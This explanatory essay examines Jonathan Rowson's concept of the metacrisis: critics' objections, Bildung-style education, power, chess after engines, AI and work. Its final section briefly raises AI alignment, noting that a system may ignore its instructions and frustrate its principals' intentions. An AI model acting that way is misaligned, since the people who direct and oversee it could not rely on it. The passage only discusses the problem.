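Rowson objects to the term "polycrisis" because it treats the world as a machine seen from outside. In Perspectiva's *Prefixing the World*, he wrote that the word leaves a person as a "despairing spectator", whereas "meta" can mean within, between and beyond. The prefix "meta" therefore directs attention to people's inner lives, their relationships and the possibility of leaving crisis thinking behind.

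Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on catastrophic risk, also uses the term "metacrisis", but he attributes it to "generator functions", the underlying dynamics that keep producing catastrophic risks, chiefly rivalry combined with accelerating technology. Nobody wants climate change, for example, but a country that cuts emissions alone bears the cost while its competitors gain. Each country therefore has a reason to delay, even if its leaders fully understand the situation.

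Rowson's account differs in putting misunderstanding at the centre, but it includes Schmachtenberger's version as the flavour of design. Rowson also likes Schmachtenberger's remark that people with the destructive power of gods need the wisdom of bodhisattvas, the Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings.

### The case for a new education

Rowson's argument for changing education can be set out in three steps:

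1. The major crises share a root in how people understand reality and the purpose of life.
2. Policy alone cannot reach that root, because policymakers work within the same misunderstanding.
3. Societies therefore need a kind of education that changes how people understand themselves and the world.

Rowson supports the claim of a shared root by quoting Robert Pirsig, author of *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*. Pirsig wrote that if people tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it, that thinking will produce another. This is a good reason to take ideas seriously, but the factory may also be rebuilt because people need its products or its owners profit from them.

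In *Mind over matter?*, Thomas Homer-Dixon and Megan Shipman, polycrisis researchers at Canada's Cascade Institute, pressed this objection while discussing Rowson's article with some sympathy. Homer-Dixon found the argument credible and important, but thought it implied "ideas all the way down" and neglected physical facts such as modern society's dependence on energy-dense fossil fuels. He said his team did not believe the world's problems had a single cause and considered any search for one reductionist. Shipman objected to a lack of clarity, asking what Rowson meant by "the denial of death at the root of climate inertia".

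Her question shows how hard the idea is to test. Rowson also connects consumerism with emotional needs and threats to democracy with scapegoating. Psychologists could study each of these links separately. To show that they are facets of one delusion, someone would have to find that they share a source or that correcting one weakens the others. Without such a test, almost any human failing can count as further evidence of the metacrisis.

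Rowson's answer in Perspectiva's *Prefixing the World* is more modest than his definition. He says that political problems arise in a culture with spiritual dimensions, and that people will flounder if they ignore these, but he denies that the problems simply have spiritual roots and therefore spiritual solutions. Shipman would accept much of that, since she agrees that some worldviews must shift. But in the same paragraph, Rowson also says that the world's problems do have an underlying cause. Only this stronger claim clearly separates metacrisis from polycrisis, and it lacks evidence, though the modest claim is plausible.

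The claim about policy has wider support. Rowson's article includes a short quiz in which he asks, among other things, whether the usual remedies of the powerful, such as regulation, technology and growth, tend to make problems worse. Homer-Dixon called the quiz a straw man, but said his team would answer that question with a "resounding 'yes'". In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson thinks it very unlikely that most powerful people would read a critique of "green growth", agree with it and give up growth as a goal in rich countries, because some apparent truths are politically unacceptable.

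However, the ozone layer has begun to recover without any change in humanity's view of reality, after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. That problem was easier than climate change, since few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. Policies can also change minds after they take effect. Bans on smoking in pubs, for example, became more popular once people had lived with them.

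Rowson's proposed remedy is Bildung, a German term for education as the lifelong moral, civic and personal formation of a human being. Rowson, in *Perspectiva in 10 Premises*, builds its curriculum around five challenges:

- Meaning: what really matters, and can people agree on it?
- Intelligibility: what is going on, and how does anyone know?
- Capability: can people do what they need to do?
- Legitimacy: who gets to decide how society changes?
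- Imagination: what would a path to a desirable world look like?

Few schools teach these directly, and citizens who could think well about them would be better prepared for most public problems. It is harder to say whether such education could work in time. Perspectiva calls its work an "urgent one hundred year project", yet *Tasting the Pickle* cites the estimate that emissions had to fall to 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. A new generation of students would gain power only after most current leaders had left. Rowson hopes for a critical mass of discerning people and does not expect a mass shift in consciousness soon.

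According to *Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger agrees that psychological factors matter but doubts that education for wisdom can succeed at scale while competition works against it. A wise company that sacrifices profit may lose its market to a less scrupulous one. Education could still help by leading voters to demand rules that bind both companies, but success would then depend in large part on politics.

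Rowson also recognises a risk of coercion. He told The Great Simplification that plans to develop whole populations to a higher level of understanding can sound "crypto fascist". He proposes instead what he calls collective individuation, in which people discover their own calling and cooperate on that basis. This is less threatening, but it gives up control over the outcome, and many people may find a calling that has nothing to do with the climate.

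### Power and the missing "we"

Talk of a crisis in everyone's understanding can also draw attention away from those with the most power. In *How do we wish to live in a fragmenting world?*, Jem Bendell finds "metacrisis" useful but says that some commentators use it to mourn the traditions and economic structures that favour people like themselves. He thinks this suits elites because it avoids a deeper reckoning with power. Bendell does not name Rowson, who makes a similar charge against the term "polycrisis", quoting the technologist Vinay Gupta's view that it hides failures of the system under "the mantle of complexity".

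Rowson accepts that responsibility for emissions is unequal, but says it would not be "entirely right" for him to blame only fossil fuel companies while he goes on with his own life. The last of his ten premises is that would-be angels can learn from the mafia, by which he means that well-intentioned people must become shrewder about power. He also wants more people to have "hyperagency", the ability to change the conditions under which they act, for example by creating a new school system rather than improving a struggling school. But his plan for spreading this power relies partly on persuading philanthropists and investors, many of whom have done well under the existing rules.

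The question of who should act troubles Rowson more than his critics. The first flavour in *Tasting the Pickle* is that "We don't have a viable We". Islanders in Tuvalu need the world to leave its coal in the ground, while a politician in a coal-rich part of India may be responsible for millions of families without enough energy. Rowson also cites the writer Dougald Hine's observation that someone at a conference always asks what "we" should do, but the people in the room have left behind the colleagues and neighbours they could do it with.

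When someone asks Rowson what to do, he replies "You tell me", meaning that the answer depends on that person's skills, character and influence. He cites Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources successfully. Those communities usually have known members and ways of enforcing their rules, but humanity as a whole has neither. In 2023 Rowson called this problem "The Impossible We?" and said that its core is the lack of any shared power able to coordinate a response and see it through.

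This creates a difficulty for his own definition, in which he blames the metacrisis on "our" misunderstanding of reality. He says he uses "we" to mean the human species as a whole, before any political divisions. But a species cannot learn or change its mind as a single person can, so any remedy has to begin with particular people, whose misunderstandings differ and who have very unequal power to do harm.

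### Second thoughts about the end of modernity

In May and June 2025, Rowson published a four-part series called "Flirting with Modernity" in his personal newsletter, *The Joyous Struggle*. Several writers he admires, including Hine and McGilchrist, had become strongly critical of the modern world. In the opening post, *Flirting with Modernity(1)*, Rowson wrote that at some point their criticism goes too far for him, and that he then wants to point out how much worse life has been and defend "the beauty, dignity and joy of normal life".

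He had never been wholly anti-modern. He favours metamodernism, which tries to keep what is valuable in modernity while taking seriously the criticism of its colonialism and environmental damage, and he had said on The Great Simplification that he was grateful for anaesthetic at the dentist. In the second post he went further and questioned the first of Perspectiva's ten premises, that humanity is living in "a time between worlds". The phrase comes from the philosopher of education Zak Stein, who supports it with long-run theories of history. In The Joyous Struggle's *Flirting with Modernity(2)*, Rowson did not dispute the details of Stein's analysis, but admitted that he repeated the phrase without conviction and felt "incredulity, discomfort, and perhaps even vainglory" when he did.

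These doubts also affect the idea of the metacrisis, since Rowson had called it "historically specific" and traced it to the exhaustion of modernity. Religious teachers and philosophers have for thousands of years accused people of misunderstanding reality. If modernity is not ending, Rowson needs another reason to think that the present misunderstanding is a new crisis.

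## What he has said about AI

Rowson has written much less about artificial intelligence than about climate change or spirituality. His remarks are scattered through books and interviews, and there is no known extended essay by him on the subject.

Rowson's earliest remarks are about chess computers, which he recommended as training partners in *Chess for Zebras* (2005). Prospect's reviewer wrote that *The Moves That Matter* (2019) contains "disquisitions on AI", and in October 2021 Rowson gave a two-part interview to the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You. In his 2023 statement of Perspectiva's premises, he discussed accelerating technology and the power of billionaires but did not mention AI by name. He returned to AI directly in a 2024 interview with Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification. He published twelve newsletter posts between 19 April and 4 July 2025, none of which mentions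 AI in its title.

When Hagens asked how he experienced the metacrisis himself, Rowson replied that he wanted ordinary life to carry on while feeling that everything had to change. He listed the dangers of economic collapse, a third world war and the "more subtle problems of AI". He said that describing the AI problems would take a whole conversation, but he expected misinformation and "a big shift in our capacity to make sense on the internet". This concern matches intelligibility, one of the five challenges in his curriculum. When anyone can produce convincing text and pictures at almost no cost, readers have to work harder to find out what is going on, and people who cannot agree on that will struggle to act together.

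Rowson also found optimistic talk about AI wearisome, because it "doesn't ring true" and distracts attention from what needs to be done. In conversation with Hagens, he called it "pre-tragic" to expect that AI will solve every problem and make everyone "fabulously wealthy". They were discussing three attitudes to life described by the philosophers Zak Stein and Marc Gafni. A contented baby is pre-tragic, a grieving person is in the tragic, and someone who has absorbed loss and is still glad to be alive is post-tragic.

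That is more a reaction than an argument, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2026), in *On chess and mathematics*, describes "stupendous" progress in mathematics in the first four months of 2026. But Rowson was objecting to the promise that AI would take care of everything, and the ability to prove theorems does not determine who gets the wealth AI creates or whether a country leaves its coal in the ground.

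### Chess after the machines

Rowson became a grandmaster in 1999, two years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so he spent his best years as a player knowing that a computer could beat the best human.

Chess engines (programs that play and analyse chess) soon became far stronger than any human. Edmonds (2018), in *Escaping checkmate*, put the rating of Stockfish, a free engine, at around 3400, when the two best humans were just above 2800. By the usual formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about three points in a hundred games.

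People kept playing chess anyway. Rowson told Hagens that there were a few hundred grandmasters when he became one and there are now at least a thousand. According to Edmonds, the 2016 world championship drew 14 million page views on a single website.

Chess machines first beat people by calculating many moves ahead, which Rowson says people do badly. When Hagens suggested that chess players think many moves ahead, Rowson called this "a bit of an urban myth". He quoted a remark by the Russian grandmaster Peter Svidler that any calculation longer than four moves has a mistake in it. Rowson thinks the main skill is perception, because a strong player quickly sees that only one or two moves deserve attention. An engine can look much further ahead. The commentator Danny King told Edmonds that a machine will play a move even if it takes 25 moves to bring a benefit.

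Perception also stopped being a human speciality. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind played its program AlphaZero against the chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero, which had trained for four hours by playing against itself, won by 64 points to 36 while examining far fewer positions per second than Stockfish.

Engines are also free of most of the faults in *The Seven Deadly Chess Sins*. They have no nerves, and they do not cling to a story about how the game should go. Materialism used to be the exception. In the 1970s people could get a program to take a pawn even when this left its other pieces disorganized, much as Rowson's confused player starts counting material. Modern engines evaluate a piece only by what it contributes to winning. Human players still commit all seven sins, and Edmonds thinks that spectators prefer human games because of such frailties.

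Rowson has another reason for valuing the other player. He said chess had given him "the legitimacy of the opponent", a habit of asking how things look from the other side, which he admits can annoy his friends. He also feels some tenderness towards a person who is "trying to do what you're trying to do". An engine is a stronger opponent, but it is not a person he could feel that tenderness towards.

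Some of the changes have made chess worse. Players have become more cautious about attacking, because engines have shown how many desperate positions a good defender can save. Spectators check their phones and then mock grandmasters' moves that they could not have found themselves. Officials banned the Georgian champion Gaioz Nigalidze for three years over a phone hidden in a toilet cubicle.

Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* argues that engines have undermined the core value of chess for ordinary players. Club regulars used to gather round a board to work out where a game had gone wrong, and now a program lists the errors at once. Rowson's distinction between knowledge and skill supports part of this complaint, since reading the engine's analysis gives a player no practice in finding the move. He advises players to play out a good position against the computer, which leaves them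 to make the decisions.

### From chess to paid work

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that people have kept playing chess rather than leave it to machines because they want to develop their own skills. He expects live music and novels to last for a related reason. AI does not value or intend anything, he writes, and audiences want to hear what it is like to be a particular human in a particular place.

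The writer Harry Cheadle's teenage years fit the first part of the argument. In *Why Does Anyone Do Anything?*, he recalls studying chess books, memorising openings and winning tournaments, although human players were "essentially obsolete" by the time he learned the game.

But most people are not paid to develop their skills. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* distinguishes products that interest people because of who made them from products that interest people because of what they contain. A chess tournament belongs in the first group, and most paid work belongs in the second. A patient, for example, pays for the right diagnosis whether or not the doctor enjoyed reaching it.

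Chess players use engines when they want a result, such as the best reply to an opening, but ban them when they want a contest. Championship games used to stop after five hours and resume the next day, which gave a player's assistants time to analyse the position. Organisers ended this practice because an engine would now reveal the best moves immediately. Only a couple of dozen players make a good living from these contests, so an activity can flourish after machines surpass people at it without giving many people an income.

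More optimistically, people may work in partnership with AI. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* predicts that reaching the top of any field will require something like the "human-machine hybridization" that chess masters have already gone through. But chess masters can't use computers during tournament games, and employers have no such rule. If a program makes better decisions alone than with a human partner, employers have a reason to remove the human.

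Mathematics is a harder case because people value its results as well as the activity. Haggstrom, who has devoted much of his life to chess and mathematics, accepts that chess has arguably fared well but doubts that this is a reason for optimism about mathematics. Mathematicians enjoy finding proofs as chess players enjoy finding moves, but universities and governments also pay them for theorems that other people can use, and a machine's theorem is just as useful.

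### Purpose without usefulness

Governments could in principle replace lost wages, but the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks in Life & Letters (2026) whether automating work would also mean an irreparable loss of value in human life. He quotes reassurances from the heads of two AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and Sam Altman of OpenAI is confident that future jobs will feel important to the people doing them, however "fake" they might look today.

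Rowson told The Great Simplification that he doubted AI would ever be conscious, but that he could be wrong. He was interested in what people do with the consciousness they have, and quoted his Perspectiva colleague Ivo Mensch, a former Zen monk, who says that the challenge in an age of AI is "to make consciousness relevant".

The labour market shows why people might need to make consciousness relevant. An employer who can get the same report from a person or a program has no reason to pay extra because the person had an inner life while writing it. In chess, by contrast, the players' experience is a large part of why the game matters. In Rowson's view, human worth does not depend on being the cleverest, and consciousness is not unique to humans. In the same interview he called the animal industry "a kind of abomination", though he admitted that he sometimes eats meat.

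His idea of a calling is more vulnerable to AI. He told Hagens that people should ask what they can do that helps, given their talents, relationships and opportunities, and he described the blessing of doing "the thing that you alone are well placed to do". A chess player can enjoy a game that a machine would have played better, but a translator who felt called to help strangers understand one another may no longer be needed. Some callings would survive because they depend on a relationship, as a parent's does. For the rest, Rowson needs to explain whether a calling has to be useful to others or only has to feel right to the person who has it.

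He came closer to an answer when Hagens asked about young people who have no calling yet. Rowson was not sure he had any advice for them, but he would ask when they lose track of time and feel most alive, alone and with others, and then what it would look like to create a world out of those feelings. People can be absorbed in this way without outperforming a machine, so this partly answers Lederman, though young people would still need an income.

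### Alignment, power and the metacrisis

In *Perspectiva in 10 Premises*, Rowson lists "exponential technology" among Schmachtenberger's generator functions, meaning technology that creates more technology at an accelerating rate. AI fits the description well, since engineers use it to write software, including the software for new AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) discuss how AI adds to existing risks and speeds up the metacrisis as a whole. Rivalry discourages AI companies from slowing down alone, just as it discourages countries from cutting emissions alone.

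Rowson did not call AI a product of the metacrisis in the premises or in the 2024 interview. That would be a bolder claim. In his sense of the word, it would mean that people build AI because they misunderstand reality and human purpose. Companies also build it because customers pay for it and their rivals are building it, and neither motive requires a delusion.

Research on AI alignment starts from a narrower problem, how to make AI systems do what people intend. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, states the difficulty in the title of an essay, *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*. Rowson is more concerned with what those intentions are. If a company wants to keep people scrolling for as long as possible, a perfectly aligned system will help it do so. Alignment researchers can reply that a system which ignores its instructions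 would frustrate wise intentions as well as foolish ones, so their problem needs solving whatever people decide to want. Many of them also ask whose intentions a system should serve, a question that overlaps with Rowson's concern.

Rowson gave no probability of an AI catastrophe in the premises or the interview, and proposed no technical measures or programme of regulation. He said he was certain that a good future depends on "a fundamental shift in our relationship to reality", and that without one some kind of collapse or authoritarian dystopia was likely. That forecast was about civilisation as a whole. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, he said he would have everyone meditate or do yoga for half an hour to an hour a day. This might make engineers and executives more thoughtful, but they would not learn from it how to test a model or when to withhold one.

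His views are closer to the debate about who controls the technology. In the premises, he complains that technological change can now alter society "at the whims of a billionaire class", and he names technology billionaires among the few who already have hyperagency. The AI researcher Dignum expressed a similar worry in *Thinking in Public* in September 2026, writing that AI will not kill everyone, but that giving companies control without accountability might. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort, to which Dignum answered that "pacing is not direction".

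Rowson asks what the economy and technology are for, which is a question about direction. But accountability also requires someone with the authority to inspect a company's systems and stop it from using them. The philanthropists and investors he hopes to persuade don't have that authority over an AI company unless they own a large part of it.
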